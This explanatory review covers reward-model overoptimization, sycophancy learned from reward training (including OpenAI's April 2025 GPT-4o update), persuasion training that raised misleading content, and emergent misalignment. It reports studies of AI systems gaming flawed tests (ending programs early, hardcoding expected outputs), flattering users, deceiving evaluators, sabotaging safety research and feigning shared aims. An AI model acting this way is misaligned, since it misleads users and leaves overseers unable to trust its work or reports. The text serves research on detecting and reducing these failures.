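
### Why the proxy is weakest among the best answers

Comparisons between random answers provide little information about the answers that strong selection picks. Of 300,000 random pairs, only about 30 have both answers in the top 1% for their prompt. The proxy therefore learns mostly to tell good answers from mediocre ones, but picking the best of 8,192 answers requires it to rank excellent answers against each other. An answer as good as the best of 8,192 would appear among 600 random answers only about 7% of the time.

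Selection also favours answers that the reward model overrates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how optimization pushes a language model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score. It adds that a single number can't preserve every difference that matters. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score.

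### When large errors decide the winner

How much harm this does depends partly on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution). Suppose that the quality of answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score equals the quality, except that one answer in 10,000 has a flaw that raises its score without affecting its quality. In the second column of the table, the flaw always adds 10 points. In the third, it adds at least 10 points, with no upper limit. Half of these errors exceed 20 points, a tenth exceed 100 and a hundredth exceed 1,000.

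| Number of answers (n) | Average quality of the winner, error always 10 | Average quality of the winner, error without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

With up to 1,000 answers, a flawed one rarely appears, so selection works. With 10,000, a flawed answer often wins. A million answers include about 100 flawed ones. If the reward model gives each of these the same 10 extra points, the best of them wins, so selection helps again. If the model's errors have no limit, the answer with the largest error wins, and its quality is only average. If flawed answers were also 2 points worse than others, the third column would end at −2.

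El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several such cases mathematically. When quality has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, quality plateaus and further selection is useless but harmless. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scorers. This can happen when the errors follow a power law, as in the third column, and have a thicker tail than quality does.

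Limiting the divergence doesn't necessarily prevent this, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time instead of one time in a million. The divergence is only 0.08, the same as in the hint example. If the reward model overrates such answers by a million points, the average reward rises by about 10,000 points, even though 99% of the answers are as good as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original. With light-tailed errors, which quickly become rarer as they get larger, the best model under a weak enough penalty on divergence can become arbitrarily useful.

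The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with light tails. This suggests that the most extreme failure is less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that selection helps at practical strengths. In the second column of the table, the errors are as light-tailed as possible, but quality still falls by almost half as the number of answers rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

These results for light tails also depend on errors being unrelated to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which large errors occur mainly with poor answers. Strong selection then lowers quality, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail. A developer therefore needs to check which answers a reward model overrates, as well as how large its errors are.

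### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train a language model with about 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. They calculated the reward with a formula instead of a trained reward model. The formula counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. They separately recorded a true reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

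During training, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole decline in accuracy.

The flat true reward partly hides this collapse because silence scores the same as an even mix of right and wrong answers. Before training, 50% of responses were correct and 40% were wrong, for an average reward of +0.10. After training, 7.2% were correct and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of about +0.04.

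A length limit probably contributed. Each response could have at most 256 tokens (word fragments), but the formula kept rewarding extra words past that limit. Responses grew from an average of 107 words to 193, and many were cut off before the answer, which the prompt asked for at the end. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell how much the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. A test with a higher limit would help separate the two explanations.

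The model may have kept its legal ability. When it answered, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but that figure is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, its accuracy on answered questions fell to one correct out of five. The experiment also used a single random seed and a model that started at chance accuracy, so it is weak evidence of how a good legal model would respond to the same reward.

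Sahoo and Shenk designed another score to detect responses that merely looked expert. It used the same features as the reward, mostly length, and by the end nearly every response scored close to the maximum. A check for overoptimization needs information that the training reward doesn't contain, such as whether the answer is correct.

### A proof about very capable agents

Best-of-n sampling can only select answers that the language model already writes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that can search through every available plan, knows how the world will respond, and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it depends only on outcomes. To keep the average true reward above a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about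 the designer's preferences:

information ≥ D(V, v)/a

Here a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the possible environments. The value v is roughly what the agent would achieve by maximizing a reward unrelated to the designer's preferences. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities V and v.

The division by *a* reflects the need for alternative safe outcomes. If the agent has only a one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach a given safe outcome, the designer has to identify about a million of them before the agent is likely to be able to reach one.

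Suppose that V is 0.5, v is one in a billion and a is one in a million. D is then about 14 bits, so the proxy needs at least 14 million bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so this requires at least 14 million comparisons, nearly 50 times as many as in the largest data set of Aouad and colleagues. Collecting that many would be expensive but not impossible.

Marklund and colleagues reach a far higher figure for a coding agent. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how much information it takes to find any safe outcome, which can be far less than it takes to describe one completely. If one outcome in a billion is safe, finding one takes about 30 bits. Finding one would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

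The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, and that whether an agent can reach an outcome is unrelated to how good it is. Learning that one outcome is harmful then reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that the amount of information required could still be prohibitive. But the groups are still unrelated to each other, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalizes across different cases.

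If those assumptions are close to true, the proof is a strong reason not to let a very capable agent maximize a fixed proxy without limit. It doesn't show that ordinary reward training leads to catastrophe, and Marklund and colleagues note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They leave open when it would be safe to train a model for a limited time and then stop updating it.

They also prove that optimizing even a proxy with very little information can improve on acting without any, provided that some of the uninformed plans are better than others and the optimization is weak enough. This is consistent with the initial rise in Gao's curves, but a developer can't use the theorem to determine where to stop.

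### Reducing overoptimization

The simplest remedy is to limit how far selection moves the language model from its starting point. Developers can stop training early or subtract a penalty from the reward as the model diverges. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, although they warned that this result might depend on the training settings. Developers still have to find the right limit by checking some of the selected answers against a better judge. In the legal experiment, accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% within the first 45 of 476 training steps, so the first check would have had to come very early.

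An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, reduces errors that differ between them. Suppose that quality and each model's error both have a variance of 1, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. A single model then has a reliability of 0.5. Averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 0.6, and raises the reliability to 0.625. Adding more models can't raise it above 0.67, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. In a 2023 paper cited by Aouad and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues likewise conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

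Developers can also lower an answer's score when the reward model has little relevant data. Suppose one answer scores 3.0 with a standard error of 1.5, and another scores 2.5 with a standard error of 0.4. Subtracting one standard error leaves 1.5 for the first and 2.1 for the second, so the second is chosen. Breeders do something similar when they shrink unreliable records towards the average. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of adjustment can succeed where selecting on the unadjusted score fails, if the data cover the relevant answers well enough. The method depends on knowing which scores are uncertain, and it doesn't help when a wrong score has a small standard error.

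New comparisons address the lack of data more directly. After a round of selection, the developer collects judgements on the model's new answers and trains a new reward model on those judgements, much as cattle breeders add recent animals to their reference population. In a random set of 300,000 pairs, only about 30 have both answers in the top 1% under the old score, so 1,000 new pairs drawn entirely from that top 1% provide far more information about top answers.

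Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by an extra

βd log k

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a single round peaks at d = 7.4 with a gain of 0.74. Four rounds over the same total distance would raise the gain to 1.76. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it. More rounds would not remove the ordinary chance error that α reflects.

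Fresh comparisons seem the most promising of these remedies because they supply information that a divergence limit or an ensemble can't. The bound of Aouad and colleagues also doesn't apply to them, since it assumes that the developer chooses all pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. But people must keep judging answers, which is work the reward model was supposed to save.

### A gold model is not a person

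In both gold-model experiments, another neural network supplied the supposedly true reward. A proxy can learn the gold model's mistakes as well as its sound judgements, and agreement on those mistakes then counts as success under the gold score. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models may be correlated with each other, so the results may not carry over to human judges.

Suppose the gold score has a correlation of 0.7 with careful human judgement. A gain of 2 standard deviations in gold score would then correspond to a gain of at most 1.4 standard deviations in human-judged quality, if all of it came from quality that the gold model measures correctly and the relationship held among the top answers. Strong selection could weaken that relationship, just as it weakens the link between proxy and gold scores, so human-judged quality might peak earlier than the gold score.

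Human labels can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was meant to grasp a ball but learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping it. The people judging the hand relied on what they could see, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would also have rewarded this behavior.

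## Flattery in models rewarded for correct answers or user approval

The robotic hand learned to look successful because people judged it by sight. A language model judged by people can similarly learn to agree with them or flatter them at the expense of truth, which researchers call sycophancy. This can happen even when a model is rewarded only for correct answers. Soubki and colleagues used such a reward with arithmetic problems, and their model still learned to follow wrong suggestions from the user.

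### Hints that are right some of the time

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters, on questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four possible answers. Most prompts contained a hint from the user, for example "My guess is B." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a sixth set of runs had no hints. A right answer earned 1 and any other answer earned 0, whether or not it matched the hint. Each run lasted 100 updates, and in each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each. The researchers ran each condition with three random seeds. For a given seed, all six conditions used the same questions, so only the hints differed.

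The sycophancy test used 512 other questions on which the hint was always wrong. The model answered each question under two different wrong hints, such as B and D when the right answer was A. The score is how often the model answers B when the hint is B, minus how often it answers B when the hint is D. A model that copies every hint scores 1, while one that ignores hints scores 0, even if it always guesses B. Simply counting agreement with wrong hints would have been misleading, because a model that guesses at random agrees with a quarter of them.

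By the end of training, models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect. The test hints were worded differently from the training hints, so the models had learned to follow more than a few fixed phrases.

### Why 50% was enough

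When a model is rewarded for correct answers, copying hints earns more reward than ignoring them if the hints are right more often than the model's own answers. With four options, a model that can only guess is right 25% of the time, so it gains from copying hints that are right more often than that.

The GRPO arithmetic gives the same threshold. If a guessing model spreads its eight answers evenly, two of them are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. When hints are right with probability p, the average push on answers that match the hint is

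1.73p − 0.58(1 − p)

This is −0.35 for hints that are right 10% of the time, zero at 25%, +0.58 at 50% and +1.50 at 90%.

For a model with some skill, copying hints breaks even when they are right about as often as the model is by itself. A model that solved 60% of the questions by itself would lose reward by copying hints that were right half the time. The result in the 50% condition therefore suggests that this model's own accuracy was below 50%. The format made the questions hard for it, because answers were limited to 16 tokens, which left little room for working, and the wrong options were all within 20 of the right one. A stronger model would probably not copy the 50% hints, but it might still copy hints that were right 90% of the time.

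Copying is also hard to undo. Once the model copies nearly every hint, its eight answers to a question are usually all correct or all wrong, in which case they contribute nothing to the update. If the hints later became unreliable, training would correct the habit only slowly, because the model would rarely produce an independent answer for the reward to favour.

Hints that were correct only 10% of the time were also informative. A guesser that avoided the suggested option would be right 30% of the time instead of 25%, and would score −0.33 on the measure of sycophancy. The models did not reach that score, possibly because 100 updates were too few to learn a strategy with such a small advantage.

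Whether this behaviour counts as sycophancy is debatable. A weak student who trusts a classmate's answers because they are usually right is using good evidence, and the habit does harm only when the classmate is wrong. The behaviour also differs from the "trait hitchhiking" in the earlier simulation by Soubki and colleagues, because following the hint was a way to earn rewards, whereas the trait in that simulation had no effect on the reward. The experiment is good evidence that a correct reward can teach a bad habit, but weaker evidence that harmless-looking rewards make unrelated traits more common.

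### Traits that no answer shows

The researchers also varied how common the trait was at the start of the simulation. If none of the possible answers had the trait, it could neither spread nor decline.

A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but a behaviour can still be too rare for training to reinforce. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it about 3.5% of the time before training, and learned to produce it reliably after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. At these rates, the quotation would appear at least once in 25% of groups of eight answers from the larger model, but in only 4% of groups from the smaller one. The difference in size could also have affected the result,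 but the researchers found the same limit when they first trained a model to avoid the quotation. That model never produced the quotation afterwards, so it never earned a reward.

Clay and colleagues got a different result when they rewarded partial success, scoring each answer by how many single-character changes would turn it into the quotation. They conclude that training with such a reward can teach a behaviour that the original model almost never shows. A trait that no answer shows in full can therefore develop if some answers show part of it and each part raises the score. Flattery ranges from a polite opening to praise for a terrible idea, so a reward that rises with approval could build it up in small steps.

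### Selection on features inside the network

Soubki and colleagues also followed traits that a reader of the answers couldn't see. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems and again rewarded only correct answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into 32,768 separate signals, called features. Of these, they tracked the five whose activity correlated most positively with correct answers, the five with the most negative correlations, and five with correlations near zero.

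They updated only the layers above the one where they measured the features, so a given text produced the same feature values before and after every update. This kept the transmission term at zero. Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, although the share of correct answers kept rising long afterwards.

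For each update, the researchers compared the change calculated from the Price equation with the change they measured on separate samples. Across three runs, the average correlation between the two was 0.98 and the average slope was 1.02, so the calculated changes closely matched the measured ones in both direction and size. Since the Price equation holds by definition, this mainly shows that 512 sampled answers were enough to estimate its terms. In the hint experiment, the calculated change in sycophancy ended within 0.033 of the measured change.

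Dividing a change into its two terms can reveal opposing effects that the total hides. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers updated all the layers, so transmission was no longer zero. One feature's average activity fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates. Answers that activated the feature had become more common, which by itself raised the average by about 0.10, but the same text now activated the feature less than before, which lowered the average by about 0.15. A developer who saw only the fall might have concluded that the reward worked against the feature. The first estimates of the two terms relied heavily on a few answers, but the researchers found the same pattern in all three runs when they checked with fresh samples.

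The calculation uses the updated model's probabilities, so it can't predict an update. The researchers did not work out what the 15 features represent, and any of them may be harmless. Their paper is a preprint, and their experiments used small models, three runs per condition and at most 100 updates. The results show how reward training can spread an untargeted trait, but not how often this happens in commercial models, which are trained for much longer.

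### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded late on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

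OpenAI published two explanations of the failure. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback and that "as a result" the model became too supportive and insincere. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, gives more detail and is more cautious about the cause.

According to the second account, OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought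 that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. It had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI established that the update included the new signal and that the updated model was more sycophantic. It is plausible but unproven that the signal caused the change. Neither account describes retraining the model without the ratings, or with one change removed at a time, which would have tested the explanation.

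The suspected mechanism is mathematically possible. If a reward is a sum of signals, a trait's covariance with the total reward is the sum of its covariances with each signal, as in the breeders' selection index. Suppose sycophancy has a covariance of −0.05 with the original reward, and each of three changes adds 0.02. Any one change raises the covariance only to −0.03, so sycophancy still declines, and testing each change separately would reveal no problem. Sycophancy grows when all three are combined, because the covariance is then +0.01.

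Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they talked more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

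The A/B test was a poor check on flattery. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, and the new reward signal came from the same kind of judgement. If users like flattery, it raises both the reward and the test result. The expert testers had less data, but they compared the model with OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, so their doubts added information missing from the ratings.

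In response, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had also said that it would change its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would change the score, and might reduce the advantage of flattery that users enjoy at the time but later regret. Neither account gives results for these measures.

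### Sales pitches, campaign messages and posts

OpenAI could not say how much of the change came from selecting for approval. An experiment with simulated audiences comes closer to isolating that effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The researchers told the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

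They compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items per task. A third model, GPT-4o, checked every message against its source for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the second method.

| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the original | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
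| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split of the contests, while the increases in deception are relative to small starting rates. Some of the pairs also combine results from different runs. The gain in sales comes from the first training method and the rise in deceptive marketing from the second. The gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric paired with it come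 from Qwen.

The clearest result is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with false claims rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose only from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Llama's social media posts became more popular while false claims in them became less common, so success with the audience doesn't always require deception.

The simulated audience saw only the two messages, not the source, so it had little reason to penalise invented details. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. But some errors look more like carelessness than persuasion. One post raised the number of deaths in a bombing from 78 to 80, which is unlikely to have made it more appealing. The experiment also had no comparison model given the same amount of training without the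 selection. Training one on a randomly chosen message from each pair would have shown how many of the new errors came from fine-tuning alone.

People reviewed ten positive and ten negative examples for each type of harm and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but ten harmless examples are too few to rule out a low rate of false alarms in its check for deception. A check that wrongly flagged 1% of honest sales pitches would pass such a review 90% of the time, and would flag about as many pitches as GPT-4o did for the untrained Qwen.

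El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of personal biographies. The gains in popularity appeared again, but the side effects changed with the audience. Misleading sales pitches rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%, while disinformation in the election task did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%.

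The gain in sales carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But they judged only the text and never received the product. Real customers can return a watch case falsely described as silicone and leave a bad review, which would make deception less profitable.

### When deception adds to success

In these experiments, a developer trained each model for a short time. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks what happens over many generations if AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each line receives. That share of computing power is the system's fitness. In the part of the model that concerns deception, fitness is a sum:

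fitness = contribution of capability + contribution of deception

Here capability means real usefulness, and deception means anything that makes a system look more useful to its evaluators than it is.

Harris first proves that fitness does not have to rise, since a system may design worse successors. But fitness does rise to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself. This is because good designs are then never lost, and the lines with the highest fitness gradually take over.

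Suppose that capability can contribute at most 10 to a system's fitness and deception at most 3. If systems inherit the two traits independently, the highest reachable fitness is 13. The population's average fitness approaches 13, so average capability must approach 10 and average deception must approach 3. Evaluators who reward a mixture of usefulness and deception therefore get the maximum of both.

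Even a tiny fitness advantage is enough for deceptive systems to outnumber honest ones in the long run, though a smaller advantage takes longer. If one locked line has a fitness of 1 and another has a fitness of 1.05 because some of its deception succeeds, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by 5% per generation. The deceptive line then needs about 94 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. With a 20% advantage, it needs about 25.

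The result depends heavily on the assumption that deception doesn't reduce capability. Dairy cows have to divide their energy between milk and fertility. If AI systems faced a similar trade-off, and each point gained through deception lowered capability by two points, selection would favor honest systems. Harris also leaves out communication between systems and any response by evaluators who discover that a line has deceived them. His theorem shows that rewarding deception is enough to make it spread in this model, but it gives no estimate of how much deception real evaluators reward.

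Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, but he notes that systems could still exploit flaws in the criteria. The hint experiment shows another limit of objective scoring, because the model learned to follow users who were wrong even though a program checked every answer against the correct one.

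### Penalising the unwanted trait

A developer who notices such a trait can subtract a penalty for it. Soubki and colleagues propose this formula but did not test it:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. In the terms of the breeders' selection index, the unwanted trait gets a negative weight.

In the hint experiment, much depends on how the trait is scored. The simplest trait score is 1 for every answer that matches the hint. When the hint is right, a right answer then earns 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, right answers still earn more than wrong ones, and GRPO cancels the penalty completely in these groups because it divides reward differences by their standard deviation. If λ is above 1, right answers earn less than wrong ones, so the model learns to contradict users who are right.

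A better choice is to penalise only answers that match a wrong hint. For the guessing model, a penalty of λ = 1 changes the push on these answers from −0.58 to −1.41, so training reinforces copying only if hints are right more than 45% of the time. A larger penalty also increases the standard deviation, so the push never gets stronger than −1.73, which is equal in size to the positive push on answers that match a right hint. The threshold therefore can't rise above 50%, however large λ is, and training would still reinforce copying hints that are right 75% of the time. The developer could avoid this by subtracting the penalty after dividing by the standard deviation, but more reliable hints would need a larger penalty because fewer of them are wrong.

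The most valid measure in the experiment was whether the model changed its answer when the hint changed. This measure is harder to use as a penalty because it compares two sets of answers rather than scoring each answer. It is better suited to periodic checks of the model during training.

For personal advice or a campaign message there is usually no answer key, so the developer needs a detector, such as another model that looks for flattery. An imperfect detector can make the problem worse. In the human review of El and Zou's checks, GPT-4o found only six of ten messages that encouraged harmful behaviour. Suppose 6% of a model's answers contain flattery that a detector recognises, and another 4% contain a kind it misses. Each round of training multiplies the ratio of undetected flattery to honest answers by 1.2, while the penalty halves the ratio for the detected kind. After ten rounds,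 the detected kind has almost disappeared, so the training looks successful to the developer, but the undetected kind has grown to 22% of answers, more than double the original 10% total for both kinds.

A penalty can still work if the detector recognises most forms of the trait and the developer keeps updating it. El and Zou suggest using their checks this way during training, but warn that no set of checks can cover every form of harmful behaviour. The developer also needs a second measure that is not part of the reward, such as hands-on testing by people who know what to look for. If OpenAI used a sycophancy test as a training penalty, it would no longer be an independent test of the finished model.

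Sometimes the developer can instead remove the advantage of being sycophantic. Hints that were right 25% of the time gave no information about the answer, and models trained on them did not become sycophantic, even though the reward included no penalty for it. The developer doesn't need to detect sycophancy in each answer to use this method, but must know that the hints cause the problem and be able to control how often they are right. OpenAI can't control how often its users are right, but it can write training conversations in which a confident user is wrong as often as chance would predict.

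## Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

The models in the hint experiment learned a habit that appeared in their own rewarded answers, but training on one narrow task can also change how a model answers questions on subjects that never came up in training. In the best-known case, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests with answers that all contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then began to give bad answers to questions unrelated to code, including harmful advice, false statements and praise for extremists. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of its data.

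*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets of the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but had users ask for it openly and for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that hiding a flaw from a user implies bad intentions, whereas supplying one on request does not.

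On eight questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked these eight because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The 20% figure therefore describes only questions on which the effect is strong. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, later studies typically used from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, so their rates also depend heavily on the choice of questions. The rate also depends on the form of the prompt. It rose from 20% to 65% when Betley and colleagues made the prompts resemble coding tasks.

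The Price equation covers this case, although nobody scored the answers that changed. Fine-tuning on code changed the answers to a question about money, for example, because the same weights produce all the model's answers. Bad answers to that question became more probable and good ones less probable, so badness covaried with the change in probability. In the simulated trait hitchhiking, by contrast, the trait spread because it was common among the rewarded answers.

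### Which models show the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two random seeds. They counted only the difference between the two versions, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model somewhat less safe. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so with both seeds, and three others did so with one.

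Both consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, and across all the models the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of parameters. But smaller models can be affected too, depending on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice.

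The side effect also appeared later in training than the skill. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still no worse than those of the secure-code version. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the average share of the task learned before the side effect appeared was also 93%. A developer could therefore save copies during training and keep the last one without the side effect.

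That remedy needs a test that can detect small changes. Schreiber and Goldstein treated a copy as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the secure-code version, so they could have missed a small difference. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

### Reward hacking in coding tasks

Betley and colleagues chose the bad answers themselves, whereas in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let reinforcement learning produce them. They trained models on coding tasks whose automatic tests had loopholes, so a program could earn the reward without solving the problem. The models learned to use these loopholes, a behaviour called reward hacking. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models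 also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims, although the reward covered none of these behaviours.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, in which a reward model gave higher scores to good answers to chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task with tools. Because the safety training had used only conversations, its effect carried over only partly to agentic tasks.

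The researchers got better results by stating in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in these tasks, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to hack, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90% in tests without the added statement. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain that the model has learned from its original training text that cheating tends to go with other bad conduct, but hacking is no longer a sign of bad character if the prompt permits it. Similarly, writing flawed code was not a sign of bad character in the control dataset, because users had asked for it.

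Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems, replaced the tests with incorrect ones and described possible hacks in the prompt. For example, a model could earn the reward by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. In runs where the model learned to hack, its scores on ten misalignment measures also got worse, starting at about the same time as the hacking. Its scores did not decline in this way in runs where it never learned to hack. With an inoculation prompt, models hacked but scored about as well on those measures as models that had never learned to hack.

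Inoculation doesn't work in every model. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit in the models tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the reassuring belief in advance, so that developers would not need to control the later training prompts. They first trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then described hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacks. When it learned to hack, however, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure, where higher is worse, and the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

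The comparison involved only four runs with the documents and five without, but the two ranges don't overlap. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so if the documents made no difference, the probability of this separation would be 1/126, or about 0.008. A developer who had only asked the model for its opinion of hacking would have expected the opposite result.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

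Realistic training data usually mixes a few bad examples with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format each answer as a piece of Python text, misaligned answers rose to 25% for the 90% mixture, and to 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code. They call this conditional misalignment. The instruction resembled the training data, but the misaligned answers were not limited to code.

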